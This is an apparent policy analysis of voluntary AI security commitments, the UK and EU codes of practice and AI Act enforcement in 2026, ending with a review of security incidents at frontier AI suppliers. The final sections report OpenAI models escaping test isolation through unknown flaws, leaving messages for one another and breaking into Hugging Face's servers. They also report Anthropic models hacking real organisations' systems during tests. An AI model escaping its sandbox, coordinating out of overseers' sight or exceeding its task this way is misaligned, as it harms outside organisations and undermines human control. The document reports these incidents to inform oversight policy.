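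Three days later, Trump issued a national security memorandum that came closer to addressing model weights. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence and intelligence officials to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technology, which may include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. Thiergart and colleagues had asked for roughly this kind of government help, for instance with vetting staff. The memorandum does not require any supplier to accept the help.

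### A framework that nobody may read

The administration finished the framework on time, an official confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August officials discussed it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not publish it.

What the public knows comes mostly from people who spoke to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a model is covered if it is closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "a risk to national security". Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and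 even the supplier's employees may have limited use of them. Such limits would be useful because suppliers often use new models internally for months before selling them, but the limits would apply only during the review.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also report that the plan exempts open models. The reason is practical, since nobody can withdraw published weights and the government has little power over Chinese developers. But Nolan points out that the exemption covers the models that worry Washington most, the strong open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

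The exemption's effect on competition is harder to judge. An exempt developer avoids a delay and some paperwork, but some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer products with the government's approval. That could also affect deployers, some of whom may want an open-weight model as a fallback. Customers can only act on this preference if they know which models the government has reviewed. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), participants and results need not become public, though OpenAI's submission of its Astra model did become public. A supplier could still advertise its participation, and an open-weight rival would have no equivalent to advertise.

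The complaint about secrecy is stronger. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, although *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) found that some smaller firms attended the August meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. They can plan their launches around the review, while a newcomer that builds a closed model may learn late in development that the model is covered. The public also doesn't know who the trusted partners are, so a regional bank cannot tell how to become one and get early help with its defences.

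In September, 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Five senators had already complained about unpredictable decisions on access to models. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), they warned that customers might stop building American models into critical work if unpublished requirements could cut off access without notice.

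Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued to enforce a request under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the organisation narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms for joining a related clearinghouse, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal basis for the scheme. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, as Bot Mutiny reports in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for it, which broadly protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

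There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. A developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an enemy that knew them would learn which skills American officials fear most. Semafor's technology columnist thinks the review's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which is useful for both attack and defence. The columnist also thinks officials have little to hide yet, because nobody has a reliable way to certify a model as safe.

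But these arguments mostly support keeping the benchmark secret, which the order already does, and don't justify keeping the procedure secret. Schools keep exam questions confidential but still publish the date, the pass mark and how to appeal. The coalition accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but asked for the standards, structure and operational details. The senators asked who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can challenge it. The government could answer most of these questions without helping anyone cheat on the benchmark.

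### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The executives were Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments, and both are large cloud providers that host other companies' models.

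Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of control, which The Tribune quotes in *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
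- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, announced no means of enforcement. MercoPress likewise notes in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) that the accord sets no consequences for a breach. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the agreed steps into law over time, but say they will take them anyway.

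The accord does not address weight security or continuity of service. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and The Tribune together quote nearly all of the short text, and neither subject appears. The signatories mention cybersecurity only as something their models might threaten. A supplier could satisfy all four layers while a foreign intelligence service was copying its weights, because the controls monitor the model's behaviour and would not cover a stolen copy running elsewhere. On weight security, the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, even though it could have cited RAND's levels.

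The 2026 accord is stronger in other respects. In 2023 the companies created no way to monitor whether they kept their promises, which Wang and colleagues call the main flaw in the design. The accord has an outside auditor and makes part of each board responsible. If a supplier's auditor reported a serious fault, directors could not easily claim they had not known.

The value of the audits depends on what the auditors check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will develop standards at regular meetings. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", MercoPress reports. A supplier could choose an easy test and pass it. But the companies could also use the meetings to add security for model weights to the shared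 standards without signing a new accord, and Anthropic already recommends SL4 to the industry.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Review framework of 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | Unpublished | 6 |
| Protection of weights | Invest in safeguards | Order covers only the government's handling of its access | No mention |
| Continuity of service | No mention | No mention in the order | No mention |
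| Outside check | Independent experts do some testing | Government agencies | Auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Who learns the results | Public reports on capabilities and limits | Government and supplier | Board committee |
| Penalty for breach | None | None in the order | None |

### Progress since the accord

The signatories had few firm deadlines until 3 December 2026, when officials met their representatives. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to announce by then how they will set up their internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance. These deadlines make the accord much easier to check,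 for example by seeing whether each company has hired an auditor on time. The auditors' work will be harder to judge because the companies have not publicly committed to publishing the reports.

Two suppliers had already given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

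OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is probably the largest practical improvement in outside oversight since 2023. Wang and colleagues could use only what companies chose to publish, whereas someone working inside a company can notice what it has left out. Redactions are reasonable in principle, because a report that described a flaw in a supplier's defences would help attackers, but they are a problem when the supplier decides what counts as confidential. A delay matters most when the finding concerns a model already in use, because deployers would keep relying on it in the meantime.

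METR resembles a bank examiner in its access but not in its power. An examiner works for an authority that can enter a bank without its consent and order it to change. METR can do neither, and it has access only because Anthropic agreed to it. A supplier that ended such an arrangement would face questions from outsiders but would break no law. METR also appears in both companies' arrangements, so the supply of trusted evaluators is concentrated too. Because METR specialises in what models can do and how they behave, its involvement gives little assurance about the protection of weights.

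The public body best placed to do this work is the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. It has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear it could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry.

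In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten more voluntary principles in Britain, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Can consumer law enforce a promise?

Londono (2026) responds to the complaint that the accord has no penalties. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could act against a company that broke its public promises. If so, a voluntary pledge would have some legal force as soon as a company made it.

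The legal basis is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The agency has applied this to security, as in 2020, when it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption that it did not provide. Under the settlement, Zoom had to run a security programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years.

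Zoom had made a specific factual claim about its product, which the FTC could check against the software. The White House promises are much vaguer. A supplier that has spent anything on safeguards can say that it kept the 2023 promise on weight security, and lawyers could dispute the meaning of "robust" in the 2026 accord. The December deadlines are more useful for this kind of enforcement, because a company that announced in January that it had hired an external auditor, when it had not, would be making the same kind of false statement as Zoom.

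Weight security raises a further difficulty, because the FTC would have to show that the statement mattered to customers. A shop that buys a customer-service tool has probably never asked about weights, since their theft mainly harms other people. A bank or a government department might well have asked, which would make a case on their behalf easier. The agency would also have to discover the breach, and Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies published nothing that met even one of the weight-security indicators. Because a company that makes no claims about its security can't be making false ones, the law could encourage suppliers to promise less, or more vaguely, unless something else requires them to be specific.

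The penalties are also weak at first. For a first deception of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and large fines follow if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had breached a 2012 order. AI can change a great deal in seven years, and a fine cannot recover stolen weights.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would act. Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with wrongdoing. Trump was talking about people who misuse AI, so the omission says little about how the FTC would treat companies that break their commitments. Private lawsuits are better evidence of which claims lawyers expect to succeed. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, the class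 action against OpenAI alleged a breach of California's law against unauthorised computer access. The lawyers chose a statute that defines the offence, although OpenAI had by then been making public commitments for three years.

Legislators can make promises easier to enforce. California's SB 53 forbids large developers, on penalty of fines, from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own published safety frameworks. The law also requires them to publish a framework, so they cannot avoid liability by staying silent, though a supplier can still write a modest one and comply with it. The FTC's order legally required Zoom to undergo outside security assessments, a duty that neither White House document imposes on any supplier. However, the FTC issued its order only after Zoom had made a claim precise enough to disprove.

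## The British and European codes of practice

The White House commitments were hard to check partly because they included so few specific measures. Two voluntary codes of practice from 2025, one British and one European, are much more detailed. The British code is not backed by an AI law, whereas the European code describes one way to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on suppliers whether or not they sign the code.

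### The British code's 13 principles

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) groups its principles into five stages of an AI system's life.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Train staff about AI threats<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Keep humans responsible |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
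| Deployment | 10. Inform users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Most of the duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators build one into their own infrastructure or do so for clients, and data custodians control who may use the data. One organisation can belong to several groups. If a bank buys a customer-service tool, the model supplier is a developer, the bank is a system operator, and the software vendor that sells the tool is probably both. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code.

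Model weights are a supplier's most important asset under principle 5. The code covers them in one sentence, which requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. Like the White House promise of 2023, it doesn't specify which attackers those protections should stop, so a supplier with SL1 defences could argue that it had complied.

Principle 6 is more precise. A supplier that sells access through an API must limit attacks made through the API, for example by capping how fast a customer can send requests, which slows attempts to train an imitation on the model's answers. It must also keep its development environments separate, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. An auditor could easily check whether a recovery plan exists and when the supplier last tested it, but the code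 sets no limit on how long the service may be down.

Under principle 11, a supplier must notify system operators of security updates and should test a major update as if it were a new model. It should also help customers evaluate changes, for instance with preview access. Under principle 8, it should log changes to its models' hidden instructions and may show customers the log. A bank that noticed odd answers could then check whether the supplier had recently changed something. Of these measures, only notifying operators of security updates is required, so a supplier could skip the rest and still comply.

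The code specifies no certificate, register or inspector. To claim compliance, a supplier would declare that it had met every "shall" requirement that applies to developers. Customers are responsible for checking the claim, which in practice would mostly mean checking paperwork. They must carry out due diligence on outside providers and should ensure that these providers follow the code.

The code also accounts for supplier concentration. A system operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the decision in writing, and the code gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification. This is realistic, but it lets a deployer keep using an insecure model when the supplier is hard to replace, provided the deployer assesses the risk and adds its own safeguards.

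### From British code to European standard

The government always intended the code to become an international standard. It took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three European standards bodies that the EU recognises. ETSI published it in April 2025 as technical specification TS 104 223, which expands the 13 principles into 72 trackable ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

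A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles and repeats the sentence on weights word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but this deadline created no duty for suppliers.

Some European standards have a kind of legal force, because a company that meets them is presumed to comply with a particular EU law. This standard appears to have no such force. The Estonian standards body's entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

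ETSI has also planned a guide to assessing conformity, TS 104 216, which would give auditors a common method. The guide was still in development in January 2026, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard lists the guide as useful reading but does not require its use.

The UK government's published figures measure support for the code, which is a poor guide to whether companies follow it. The *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses to the consultation, mostly from organisations, including industry associations that answered for their members. Eighty per cent supported the plan. A voluntary code is easy to support, and a company that supported this one in 2024 may never have changed its security as a result.

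### Attackers and weights in the European code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) is for models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

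Each signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes the outsiders as roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with strong hacking infrastructure but no prior access to the target. These outsiders are similar to the attackers SL3 should stop.

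The code's list of attackers does not name states. A supplier whose models interest a foreign intelligence service should presumably count that service as an "expected" attacker, but the supplier makes the initial judgement. The code is stricter on insiders, who include senior managers, spies who have joined the staff, and AI models that copy their own weights out of the company. Anthropic signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which is hard to reconcile with this definition.

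For weights that the supplier has not released, the chapter lists measures such as these:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds them
- alerts if anyone copies them to a device that the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and transit, and decryption only into temporary memory
- hardware that isolates them during use, where appropriate
- a check at least every six months on which people and programs have access
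- background checks on staff and contractors who could reach them

A supplier may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model suppliers. The report also describes the security goal and how far the defences match guidance such as RAND's. The supplier normally sends it by the time a model goes on sale and may redact it only where national security law requires. If somebody steals the weights, the supplier must send a first report within five days of learning of the theft.

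The chapter also has weaknesses. It calls for regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a company will rarely admit to that. The duty to protect model weights also stops applying to any model less capable than one with openly available weights. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) also describes this exemption. It makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but it lets suppliers stop protecting their older models as open-weight ones overtake them.

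The chapter contains little about availability. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Supplier outages are not among them. The chapter counts the number of businesses using a model as a factor that can raise its risk, but it sets no maximum downtime and no notice period for withdrawing a model.

### What signing changes

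Twenty-one companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed the whole code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list was slightly longer at first, as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* shows, and signatories may withdraw at any time. The total is a poor measure of how many companies the security chapter covers, because its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 would have models that fall under it.

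xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Meta refused to sign any of the code and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not listed as signatories either.

Meta remains bound by the law despite its refusal. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Suppliers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

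Signing the code makes it easier for a supplier to show that it meets these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that has not signed must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing each with the code, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can do so and still break the law.

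The Commission has been especially lenient about weight security. It gave the cybersecurity measures as its example of work that signatories might need time to finish, and said it would treat signatories that had not finished as acting in good faith. Weight security was also where companies scored worst on the White House commitments. The Commission's FAQ sets no end date for this leniency, which leaves suppliers some room to put off the most expensive measures.

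### First enforcement of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a supplier to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission) describes informal talks with suppliers as the first choice, with these powers in reserve. Companies that build on a supplier's model can report suspected breaches through a confidential channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A small software vendor that cannot risk offending its only supplier might use this channel.

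A supplier with $20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined at most $600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. If it expected a one-in-five chance of that fine in a given year, the expected cost would be $120 million. That could pay for much of what the code lists, though probably not for SL5. Having to withdraw its model would hurt the supplier more, but would also cut off every European deployer that relies on the model. The Commission's strongest threat is therefore less believable against the suppliers that are hardest to replace.

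The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Other reports give 30 as the total for both sets, so it is unclear how many suppliers had to answer about security. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

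In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is the clearest example so far of the law adding to voluntary disclosure, because the AI Office could formally demand more.

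It is uncertain whether the Act covers those incidents, and lawyers dispute its reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Virkkunen, by contrast, says the rules cover a model's whole life, and signatories to the code accept that they should manage risks during development too.

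Whether the law applies before release matters for weight security because a supplier's strongest model is often unreleased, and a thief would want that model most. If the law applies only from release, the supplier's promise under the code is all that protects the weights in the months before, and the supplier can withdraw its signature.

The Commission's requests for information so far are not findings that a supplier broke the law, and it may be too early to expect such a finding. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July. Its AI safety team had 38, while the code's drafters had recommended 100. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the 2027 budget, and is building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission*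 (2026).

Political pressure could also discourage large penalties. When the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Before August, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission urging it to use its new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

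### Britain's next steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026, giving its view of the challenges that frontier developers face. AISI is well placed to advise on them because it tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release, and so sees more of the suppliers' work than most outsiders do. But it has no regulation to enforce and, like METR, depends on the suppliers' consent for access.

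Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters in the summer that the government would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary safeguards no longer protected the public adequately (reported in TLT, 2026). He did not say what would count as failure. Without a clear test, such as a deadline for publishing outside audits, suppliers cannot tell what they must do to avoid regulation.

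### Does a law make a voluntary code work better?

The number of signatures is weak evidence, since 16 companies joined the White House commitments even though no law backed them. A supplier that ignores the British code faces no consequence under it, while Meta refused to sign the EU code but still has to meet the legal duties. Suppliers that signed the EU code have to give the AI Office documents that the researchers who scored the White House commitments never saw. Legal duties also give suppliers a reason to choose a detailed code, because following one saves them from devising and defending their own method.

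These advantages are in oversight. Nobody has published evidence that the European code has made a supplier guard its weights better, and the leniency on cybersecurity suggests that some signatories were far from meeting the code's requirements. If the Commission never penalises anyone, companies may come to treat the law as another pledge.

Another objection is that suppliers helped to write the rules. Virkkunen called the code "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the Commission gathered comments in workshops for suppliers. But independent experts drafted the code and also heard from civil society, so this was not self-regulation. A code on protecting weights would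 also be worse without advice from the engineers who protect them. The British consultation drew on industry too, but a weak British code would do the public less harm, since no authority accepts it as a way to meet a legal duty.

Suppliers probably have the most influence over the definitions. The European code defines "best practice" as what suppliers of the most advanced models accept as best, and security measures can count as "appropriate" on that basis. With 5 to 15 such companies, a handful of them could keep the standard low by not doing more. The code partly guards against this by adding that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice. The AI Office is due to review the code at least every two years. It could then specify which attackers, including states, suppliers would have to defend against at each level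 of capability, so that the standard would no longer depend on what suppliers already do.

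## Security incidents at frontier AI suppliers

Most security standards for suppliers are meant to stop intruders from copying model weights. The incidents that suppliers disclosed in 2026 instead involved contractors using a restricted model without permission and models under test breaking into other organisations' systems. As far as the suppliers know, nobody copied any weights.

### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

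Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so in April 2026 the company released it only to a small group of organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The group included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

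On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who feared reprisal. Fortune (2026) relayed that one of the group was an Anthropic contractor and that the group had information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI. The group was reportedly not using the model for cyberattacks. The next day, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said it had found no intrusion beyond one vendor's environment.

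Anthropic gave more detail on 14 August in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. The contractors got no weights or customer data. This is probably the case Bloomberg reported, since the month, the vendor route and the length of access all match, but neither The Next Web nor rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), connects the two.

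Anthropic responded quickly, cutting off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the contractors had already had the model for two weeks, and someone outside the company had to raise the alarm.

The same report disclosed a much larger gap on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. Anthropic normally runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the contractors' traffic. That traffic included about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had vetted. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its previous Risk Report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

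The missing control was oversight of contractors' access, which the voluntary standards covered poorly. RAND's security levels and the 2023 White House security commitment both concern model weights, which the contractors did not access. The European code requires background checks only for contractors who could access the weights. The British code comes closest because it applies to systems as well as weights and includes a principle on supply chain security, but it does not specify how closely a supplier must supervise a vendor's staff. A supplier could therefore meet most of these standards and still lose control over who uses its most dangerous model.

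Anthropic closed the flaw on the day it learned of it. In early April, it had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences for other reasons. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data. Vendors may still be a weak point. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a report that AI agents had reached the company's business systems through third-party software.

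### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry, including many of the open-weight models that deployers might use as a fallback. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

The test gave each model a piece of software to break into and a hidden answer to find. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the safeguards it puts on its products. It relied instead on isolation, running the models on virtual computers without direct internet access. The models found previously unknown flaws in a service inside that environment and used them to get out. They also left messages for one another, so that what one discovered helped the rest.

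| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A model in training reaches the internet from a closed environment. An OpenAI team sees signs of such activity in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 8 July | The models' activity causes an outage in an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds the service, and the models get out again |
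| 10 to 12 July | The models find and use exposed Hugging Face credentials, then take over some of its servers |
| 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, removes it and publishes an account |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI links its models to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and publishes |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the date of the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was slow to notice the problem, with 54 days passing between the first unintended internet access and the alert that stopped the tests. It was quick to publish a statement, which came one day after the incident was linked to Hugging Face.

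The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for its internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with the public models and datasets on the company's platform. This mattered more than the stolen data, because an altered version of a popular model could have reached everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

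The incident did less harm to other organizations. The models entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and used four accounts on four other services. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

Hugging Face had trouble investigating the attack because it depended on other companies' models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands. Safeguards on the frontier models available through commercial APIs blocked these requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. It now advises defenders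 to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. A second commercial supplier might not have helped, since its safeguards could have blocked the same requests. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models.

### Why OpenAI missed the signs

Only some of the incident's causes were technical. The people who handled the outage in early July did not know what the other team had seen in May, so they treated the problem as a fault in one service and restarted the tests. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is probably optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident.

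The test itself made the problem worse, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another were among them. A model that keeps trying a task it cannot solve honestly has more reason to look outside the test. OpenAI also found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Deployers who use the finished product therefore face a much lower risk of this behaviour than the incident would suggest.

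OpenAI has since taken expensive measures that no regulator had ordered. It has isolated its test systems more strictly, and it now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they train or take tests with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the June alert as severe, this rule might have ended the test two weeks before the break-in. The company also paused part of the training of its latest models, and as of late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

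The voluntary British code covered the control that was missing in this case. It requires developers to keep their development environments separate, but does not specify how to test the separation. The isolated network in the SL5 draft goes much further. Models inside it could still have spread through OpenAI's own systems, but they could not have reached Hugging Face. The White House accord of September, which came after the incident, also covers break-ins of this kind.

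### Tests at other suppliers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left it connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

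In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model's harmful code ran on 15 outside systems. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic later reran parts of that test and found that the model usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

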